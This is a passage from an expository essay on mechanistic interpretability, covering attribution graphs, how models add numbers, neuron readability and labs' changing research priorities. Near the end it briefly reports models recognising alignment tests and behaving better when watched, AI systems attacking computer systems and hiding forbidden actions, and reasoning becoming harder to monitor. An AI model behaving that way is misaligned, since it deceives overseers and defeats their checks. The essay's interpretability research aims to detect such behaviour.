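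This is why they call a graph an "execution trace", which in programming is a log of what a program did on one run. Suppose a shop's program adds a delivery charge of 10 per cent to orders under £50 and delivers larger orders free. The trace for a £30 order records 30, 3 and 33. Someone reading it can check the arithmetic, but can't tell that the program treats larger orders differently. The program's source code contains both cases, and a mechanism claim is an attempt to write down the equivalent for part of a model.

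### What a single trace leaves out

An attribution graph for one prompt doesn't show which other prompts the model processes the same way. The Dallas result might hold for every US city, only for large ones, or only for that prompt.

A graph also contains values instead of variables. The Dallas graph has a node for Texas, but a general claim needs "the state", which is Texas on one prompt and California on another. The Oakland graph supplies the second value, but the evidence that the two are interchangeable came from the experiment that swapped Texas for California. The variable may have limits, because places that aren't US states were harder to swap in, and Lindsey and colleagues think they may fit less naturally into the circuit.

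Without a scope and variables, a graph makes no predictions about new prompts. The claim about the indirect-object circuit predicted what would happen if both names occurred twice, and the prediction was only partly right. By contrast, the Dallas graph could be accurate even if the model handled Oakland completely differently.

A graph is also of limited use for explaining why the model didn't give another answer, because it omits inactive features. To find these features, Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts, or ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones become active.

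Finally, per-prompt graphs lose the shape of the model's representations. A model might represent 35 and 36 as neighbouring points on a curve, but a graph would show them as two separate nodes, without indicating that they are closer to each other than to 80. Researchers have studied addition in enough ways to illustrate each of these losses.

### What one sum shows

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95. The graph has several parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to features for sums ending in 5. The others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision and lead to features for sums of about 92. Together, these features support the answer 95.

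Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers weakened the later size features but left the last-digit path alone. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 did the opposite, and Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the correct first digit but the last digit of 9 + 9.

That result suggests that when one last digit is missing, the model adds the other to itself. This rule predicts an answer of 92 if the 9 is suppressed instead, but when Ameisen and colleagues tried this on the same sum, Haiku answered 91. They advise readers to be skeptical of such patterns.

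### What ten thousand sums added

Ameisen and colleagues then studied all 10,000 addition problems that use two numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature they drew an operand plot, a grid with one cell per problem, coloured by how active the feature is. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers appears as a stripe, one that responds to a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to the last digits of both numbers appears as a regular pattern of dots.

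An operand plot completely describes a feature's activity on these sums. The plots revealed mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but the researchers had thought it meant "the sum ends in 5" because of what came next in the passages that activated it. They call it a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table.

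They also found a reason why the model needs such an intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$, where $u$ depends only on the first number, $v$ only on the second, and $c$ is a constant. For any four numbers, therefore,

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = h(x,w) + h(z,y).$$

If the feature is active on both $x+y$ and $z+w$, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. Because of it, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. A feature active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A lookup-table feature can satisfy the constraint, because exchanging the second numbers of 36 + 59 and 16 + 79 gives 36 + 79 and 16 + 59, whose numbers also end in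 6 and 9.

This constraint follows from the architecture and applies to every sum. Collecting more graphs could not have established it, because it is a claim about which features are impossible.

Studying the sums together also made the virtual weights easier to read. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most of the connections between them made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Of these two, the graph for 36 + 59 contained only the one for 6 + 9.

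### Numbers on a helix

Other researchers started from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on every whole number from 0 to 360. They looked for regular changes in the residual stream as the number increased. Some parts of it rose steadily, while others repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They therefore modelled the state for a number $a$ as

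$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the data and the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that it goes round once every $T$ numbers. The first term stretches the circles into a helix.

On this account, the model adds numbers by rotating around circles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn from the start and 59 is nine tenths. They add up to one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, 36 and 59 are 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn, which add up to 0.95, the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers.

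*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. The experiment changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's state at that number with the helix's approximation of the original state. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for restoring the full original state and 6.13 for a standard compression that also used nine dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

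This is a mechanism claim with variables, and it makes a prediction for every sum of two numbers below 100. The evidence for it has gaps, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP layers combine two helices into a third. They suspect that the layers use identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b.$$

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports similar helices in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama. The paper suggests that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses together.

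### Do transcoders shatter the helix?

Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover the helix. In the 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues say transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like this one. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing the MLP's output with few active features, but not for keeping neighbouring numbers close together. A circle can therefore end up as unconnected features, each covering part of it.

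Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts of addition as complementary. The last-digit path does the same job as the circle with period 10. The approximate paths resemble the circle with period 100, on which neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart. Some of Haiku's features also have operand plots like those of GPT-J neurons. The match isn't perfect, because Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which circles of these periods can't describe. The two accounts also come from different models, so comparing them can't show that they describe the same computation.

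*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) compared both descriptions within Haiku on another task. The task was to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires the model to count the characters in each line. On one prompt, the attribution graph contained two features for the current position, one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at roughly 45 to 65. A search over many texts found ten such features, which together covered the whole line.

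Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's internal state for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve that lay almost entirely within six dimensions. The ten features reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate a position between them. The features here therefore work as approximate coordinates on the curve, which lets ten of them represent 150 counts. When the researchers moved the model's state to another point on the curve, Haiku changed where it broke the line.

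The curve also makes one step much easier to describe. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, which lets them detect when the line is nearly full. Described in terms of features, the same step is a large set of separate connections between counts and widths. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax". But they made little progress when they first tried to work without the graph, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Studying curves like this also takes researchers a lot of time, and is hard for concepts that don't lie on an obvious scale.

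Olah separates two complaints that this debate tends to mix. One is that a transcoder's description is more complicated than it needs to be, as when it divides a curve into many features, though such a description can still be true. The other is that the description is false because the transcoder reaches the right output through a computation the model doesn't use. It isn't clear how far the second complaint applies to addition, because the false shortcut in the toy network of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also looked like a lookup table. The parallelogram constraint shows that addition needs an intermediate step, but not that the model uses a table for that step.

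### One mechanism for sums and months

The clearest evidence that these descriptions fit together comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this rather than move six places round a circle, even though it represents the months on one.

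Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving part of Llama's state from one prompt to another. When they moved it from "6+8=" to a question about months, Llama answered "February". It made such conversions about as reliably as it normally answers questions about months. When they moved the state from the question about August to an unrelated sum, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across these transfers from months to sums, it gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never named a month.

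The same test can show where a mistake occurred. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. In 63 per cent of transfers from month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, the resulting number showed that it had added correctly before failing to convert the sum into a month.

The addition takes place largely in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. Different groups of these neurons compute the sum for circles with different periods. Each neuron's activity has the same period as the circle it writes to, so the computation can be described in terms of either separate units or circles.

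The account is still incomplete. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their natural size to change Llama's answers by moving its state around them, so other parts of the model probably contribute. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language version of the study, calls the evidence "compelling, but incomplete".

The claim covers sums, months, weekdays and hours, but only in one model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) warns that similar representations of numbers can function differently in different models. In models trained only on addition, how text is split into tokens determines whether circles appear. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting representation depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

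Claims about the shape of representations also need a stated scope. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, searched Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models for curves like those in the line-breaking study, using tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. They found simple curves when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

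### What averaging hides

General claims can also lose information. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), whose indirect-object traces fell into several families, argue in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that averaging over a task's prompts can merge different mechanisms into one. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the original model, without transcoders.

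ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it looks for the signals that made the head attend where it did:

1. It splits the matrix that produces the head's attention scores into pairs of directions. Each pair is a possible channel through which earlier components can influence the head.
2. It estimates how much each earlier component, writing along each direction, contributed to the head's attention. This estimate accounts for competition between token positions.
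3. It removes the largest contributions one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
4. It repeats the process for the attention heads that sent those signals.

These circuits explain attention, which is held fixed in ordinary attribution graphs, but they don't show what caused an MLP layer to send a signal. The threshold is also a rule of thumb.

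Franco and colleagues used 3,000 prompts, made from 15 wordings and the two possible orders of the names. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by which name came first, while those of a similarly sized Pythia model grouped mainly by wording. The groups were much less distinct when the researchers compared only heads and MLP layers and ignored the signals between them, so a hand-built circuit that lists only heads would miss much of this difference.

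Head 9.9, one of the name movers in the original circuit, uses different cues depending on whether the answer is the first or second name. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses this signal to find it. If the answer is the first name, that signal can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

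Franco and colleagues interpret these as different mechanisms feeding the same head, but part of the difference could be a single variable with two values. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared, which changes when the names swap places. The signals into head 9.9 also pointed in partly opposite directions for the two orders, as they might if one variable had changed sign. By Wang and colleagues' fitted formula, reversing only the position information gives a logit difference of about −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, so the model should prefer the wrong name. Tracing each prompt separately can't distinguish two mechanisms from one mechanism with a variable. Researchers could test this by moving the signal from one kind of prompt to the other. The differences between wordings in Pythia would still need another explanation.

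Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and tested a multilingual model, mGPT. The model used many of the same components in all four languages. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so some signals are shared by all the languages and others are specific to one. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Differences between circuits correlated with differences in grammar (0.83) and with distance in the languages' family tree (0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare. Averaging over all four languages would have kept the shared components but hidden this pattern.

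Researchers can summarise a group of prompts by choosing the circuit that is most similar on average to the others. Because this is a real circuit from one prompt, it can't combine steps that never occur together. But it contains specific values, such as the names in that prompt, instead of variables, so a researcher who wants a general claim has to work out which parts would change with another pair of names.

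Not everyone needs a general claim. If a model gives a patient one piece of bad advice, an investigator wants to know what happened on that prompt, which an average over a thousand medical questions could hide. Wu and Barez developed their single-prompt circuits partly to explain individual decisions like this one.

### From many graphs to a general claim

A large set of graphs can support a general claim by induction. If researchers draw 300 sums at random from a larger set and find a last-digit path in every graph, they can be 95 per cent confident that the path occurs in at least 99 per cent of the sums in that set, assuming the graphs are correct. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so researchers could trace them all and remove the sampling uncertainty.

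But someone has to decide which set the claim covers, and the graphs don't settle this. Extending the result from 36 + 59 to 136 + 59 is riskier than it may seem, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. In Llama, it would be right to extend the result from sums to months, though that may seem reckless. A collection of graphs for prompts with plus signs would contain no evidence about either case.

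Someone also has to say what the graphs have in common. Suppose a feature is active in the graphs for 36 + 59, 46 + 49 and 16 + 79. At least three descriptions fit, and they make different predictions about other sums:

| Possible description | The three traced sums | 26 + 19 = 45 | 38 + 57 = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers end in 6 and 9 | Active | Active | Inactive |
| The sum ends in 5 | Active | Active | Active |
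| The sum is 95 | Active | Inactive | Active |

Tracing 56 + 39 or 66 + 29 would add graphs without ruling out any of these descriptions. The sums in the last two columns would distinguish them, but a researcher has to think of the alternatives to know to trace those sums. Ameisen and colleagues confused the first two descriptions when they labelled a real feature, and corrected this by looking at all the sums. Software could also propose descriptions and choose sums to test them, but it would then be making general claims as well as collecting graphs.

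One such claim about Haiku might be that suppressing the features for the last digits changes the last digit of the answer but not its approximate size, when the prompt is a sum of two numbers below 100 written after "calc:". Anyone with access to the model and its dictionary could test this on a sum that nobody has traced. A stronger claim, that Haiku replaces a missing last digit with a copy of the other number's last digit, has already failed, because Haiku answered 91 rather than the predicted 92.

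## Is a growing catalogue of circuits worth building?

Ameisen and colleagues had to study 10,000 sums to describe part of how one model adds numbers below 100. Researchers disagree about whether to keep collecting findings like this, and they are often arguing about different things. Some doubt that anyone can catalogue circuits reliably, which experiments could test. Others think even a reliable catalogue would be a poor use of effort now, because AI companies need help with models that already misbehave. More accurate graphs wouldn't resolve this second objection, because it is about priorities.

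### The comparison with biology

In their 2025 review, researchers from five organisations compare interpretability to biology, where people collected and classified observations long before they had theories to explain them. On this view, an attribution graph can be worth keeping even if it doesn't establish a general mechanism, because it gives researchers a hypothesis to test. Without the graph of Haiku's rhyme, for example, other researchers would have had little reason to experiment on the newline.

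A catalogue of circuits may not stay useful for as long as a catalogue of species. Species change slowly, and related species inherit organs from common ancestors, so a description of one animal helps explain others. AI companies often replace a model within months, and models trained separately have no common ancestor. Some mechanisms still recur across models. The two-step reasoning from Dallas to Austin seems to, but few of the models tested so far use the newline as Haiku does.

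### Are neurons readable after all?

A catalogue would be easier to build if its entries could be neurons, which come with the model and don't depend on a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that they can be. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that helped persuade researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks that reading of the evidence was wrong. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he says *Zoom In*'s neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape they share.

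That neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image classifier. When researchers first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. The original architecture still produced messy deep layers when he retrained it, so his better tools can't explain the whole difference.

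Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to pack unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should instead have had the most neurons that mixed such concepts.

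For language models, he gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

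Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses as it develops. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

The 90 per cent figure therefore depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and says the figure also changes with how many weak activations one includes. The retrained image classifier is stronger evidence, because it went from almost no readable neurons to nearly all of them being readable. But it is much simpler than a language model.

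### The sceptical replies

The news report on the essay also quotes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. The other critic, Jacob Hilton from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's. Researchers could identify what nearly every neuron does and still be unable to explain most of what a model does, because they would also need to know how the neurons work together.

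The number of neurons involved may be a bigger obstacle. Goodfire's companion study measured this in only one Qwen model, where removing most neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent as the models grew. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token. This suggests that a reasonably complete neuron graph gets larger as models grow, even if every node has a clear label, though it doesn't show that the neurons are hard to read.

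Another reply concerns the text on which researchers test explanations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model will do in new situations and be more informative than reading the prompt. It suggests tests that include nonsense text, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. A catalogue based on ordinary text could be accurate for most uses and still fail on the unusual inputs that safety researchers care about most.

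Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She expects models to compress many features into the residual stream, where space is short, but not into MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers could interpret the neurons fairly easily but would still struggle to interpret the connections between them, since those pass through the residual stream. A list of neurons would be much more reliable than a list of circuits.

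It is also unclear what should count as one circuit in a catalogue. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, set out to describe how circuits compete and survive during training, but concluded that the harder problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins. Predictions about training changed a great deal depending on how a circuit was defined. Without an agreed definition, two catalogues of the same model could list different numbers of circuits even if their compilers agreed about every experiment.

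### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its priorities before Cammarata's essay appeared. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team no longer tries to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its aim is to help the world prepare for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The team now starts from a problem that matters for that aim and chooses a "proxy task", a test on current models that shows whether it is making progress.

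This advice comes partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with few active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before the features became useful. Nanda and colleagues say they learned far more from specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that this was mostly false.

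Their main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company found no misaligned behaviour in its usual alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that represented awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need to know which circuit recognised the tests, and sparse autoencoders gave no better results than this simpler method.

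Many of the best-studied circuits come from GPT-2 Small and other tiny models, which Nanda and colleagues consider too different from current systems to be a good default for research. They also think most findings about today's models are useful mainly as evidence about which methods work. If so, a future researcher would gain more from knowing how Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit than from knowing which 26 heads are in it.

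They still recommend attribution graphs as a standard tool wherever transcoders already exist, and count the discovery of planning in Haiku among the successes of learned features. In their experience, such features help researchers find things they weren't looking for. When researchers can already state their question, a dataset designed for it usually works better. This is a good reason to compute a graph when a model does something puzzling, but not to compute thousands in case someone needs them later.

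### The case for curiosity

One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world even after working them out, let alone before. So researchers who must explain in advance how their work will help may never begin the most valuable projects.

Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true, and say that some of the field should do undirected research, though members of the team disagree about how much. But they expect researchers to do too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. If researchers find none, Nanda and colleagues think they should normally move on.

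Supporters of a catalogue have a good example in Darwin, who drew on large collections of specimens, but successful cases don't show how many collections led nowhere. The argument from curiosity also better supports having a researcher follow up a surprising graph than having software trace every sentence in a dataset. Patel and colleagues, for example, still needed people to pick out the interesting graphs after software had ranked them.

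Another objection is that a focus on measurable tasks can come at the expense of understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that studying a model's internals takes more resources, but researchers who do it have to compete on the same scores as those who only read its outputs. Methods then survive if they score well, whether or not they explain anything. A correct account of how a model adds numbers would probably score badly, since it doesn't help anyone detect a dangerous model this year. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this objection by allowing tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the effect of a new intervention. Many circuit studies already include such tests, but the team also wants what is being explained to matter for safety.

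### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, the team that introduced these attribution graphs also announced a change in its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the team's older aim as a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also looking for ways to describe a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

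One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision.

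These reasons concern urgency and would apply even if the older programme were going well. They don't count against per-prompt explanations, which suit such investigations. But attribution graphs work best on short prompts, and an AI agent may base its actions on many pages of text.

In a newer method from Anthropic, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words, and another to reconstruct the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Auditors can read the descriptions directly, which is faster than labelling features and tracing edges, but the descriptions don't identify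 the parts of the model that produced the state. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful wording, so a description can include things the state doesn't represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods.

### Who would use a catalogue?

Automation makes a catalogue easier to justify. Language models can already annotate graphs cheaply, and Cammarata expects AI agents to run the routine experiments as well, so a catalogue might take little human time. But people would still have to check a sample of the findings, and the same agents could do other safety research instead, so researchers would still have to decide whether the catalogue should take priority.

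A separate question is whether anyone would use the entries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks in open models. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

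Shone and Dunlap also compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. An auditor could use the changes in each neuron to find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in the model. The comparison with biology works better here, because the fine-tuned model descends from the original. In the cases Shone and Dunlap studied, fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons already had, so one set of descriptions might serve many later versions of a model. But such a catalogue would describe individual neurons, and the tests don't show that an auditor would do better with a catalogue of whole circuits.
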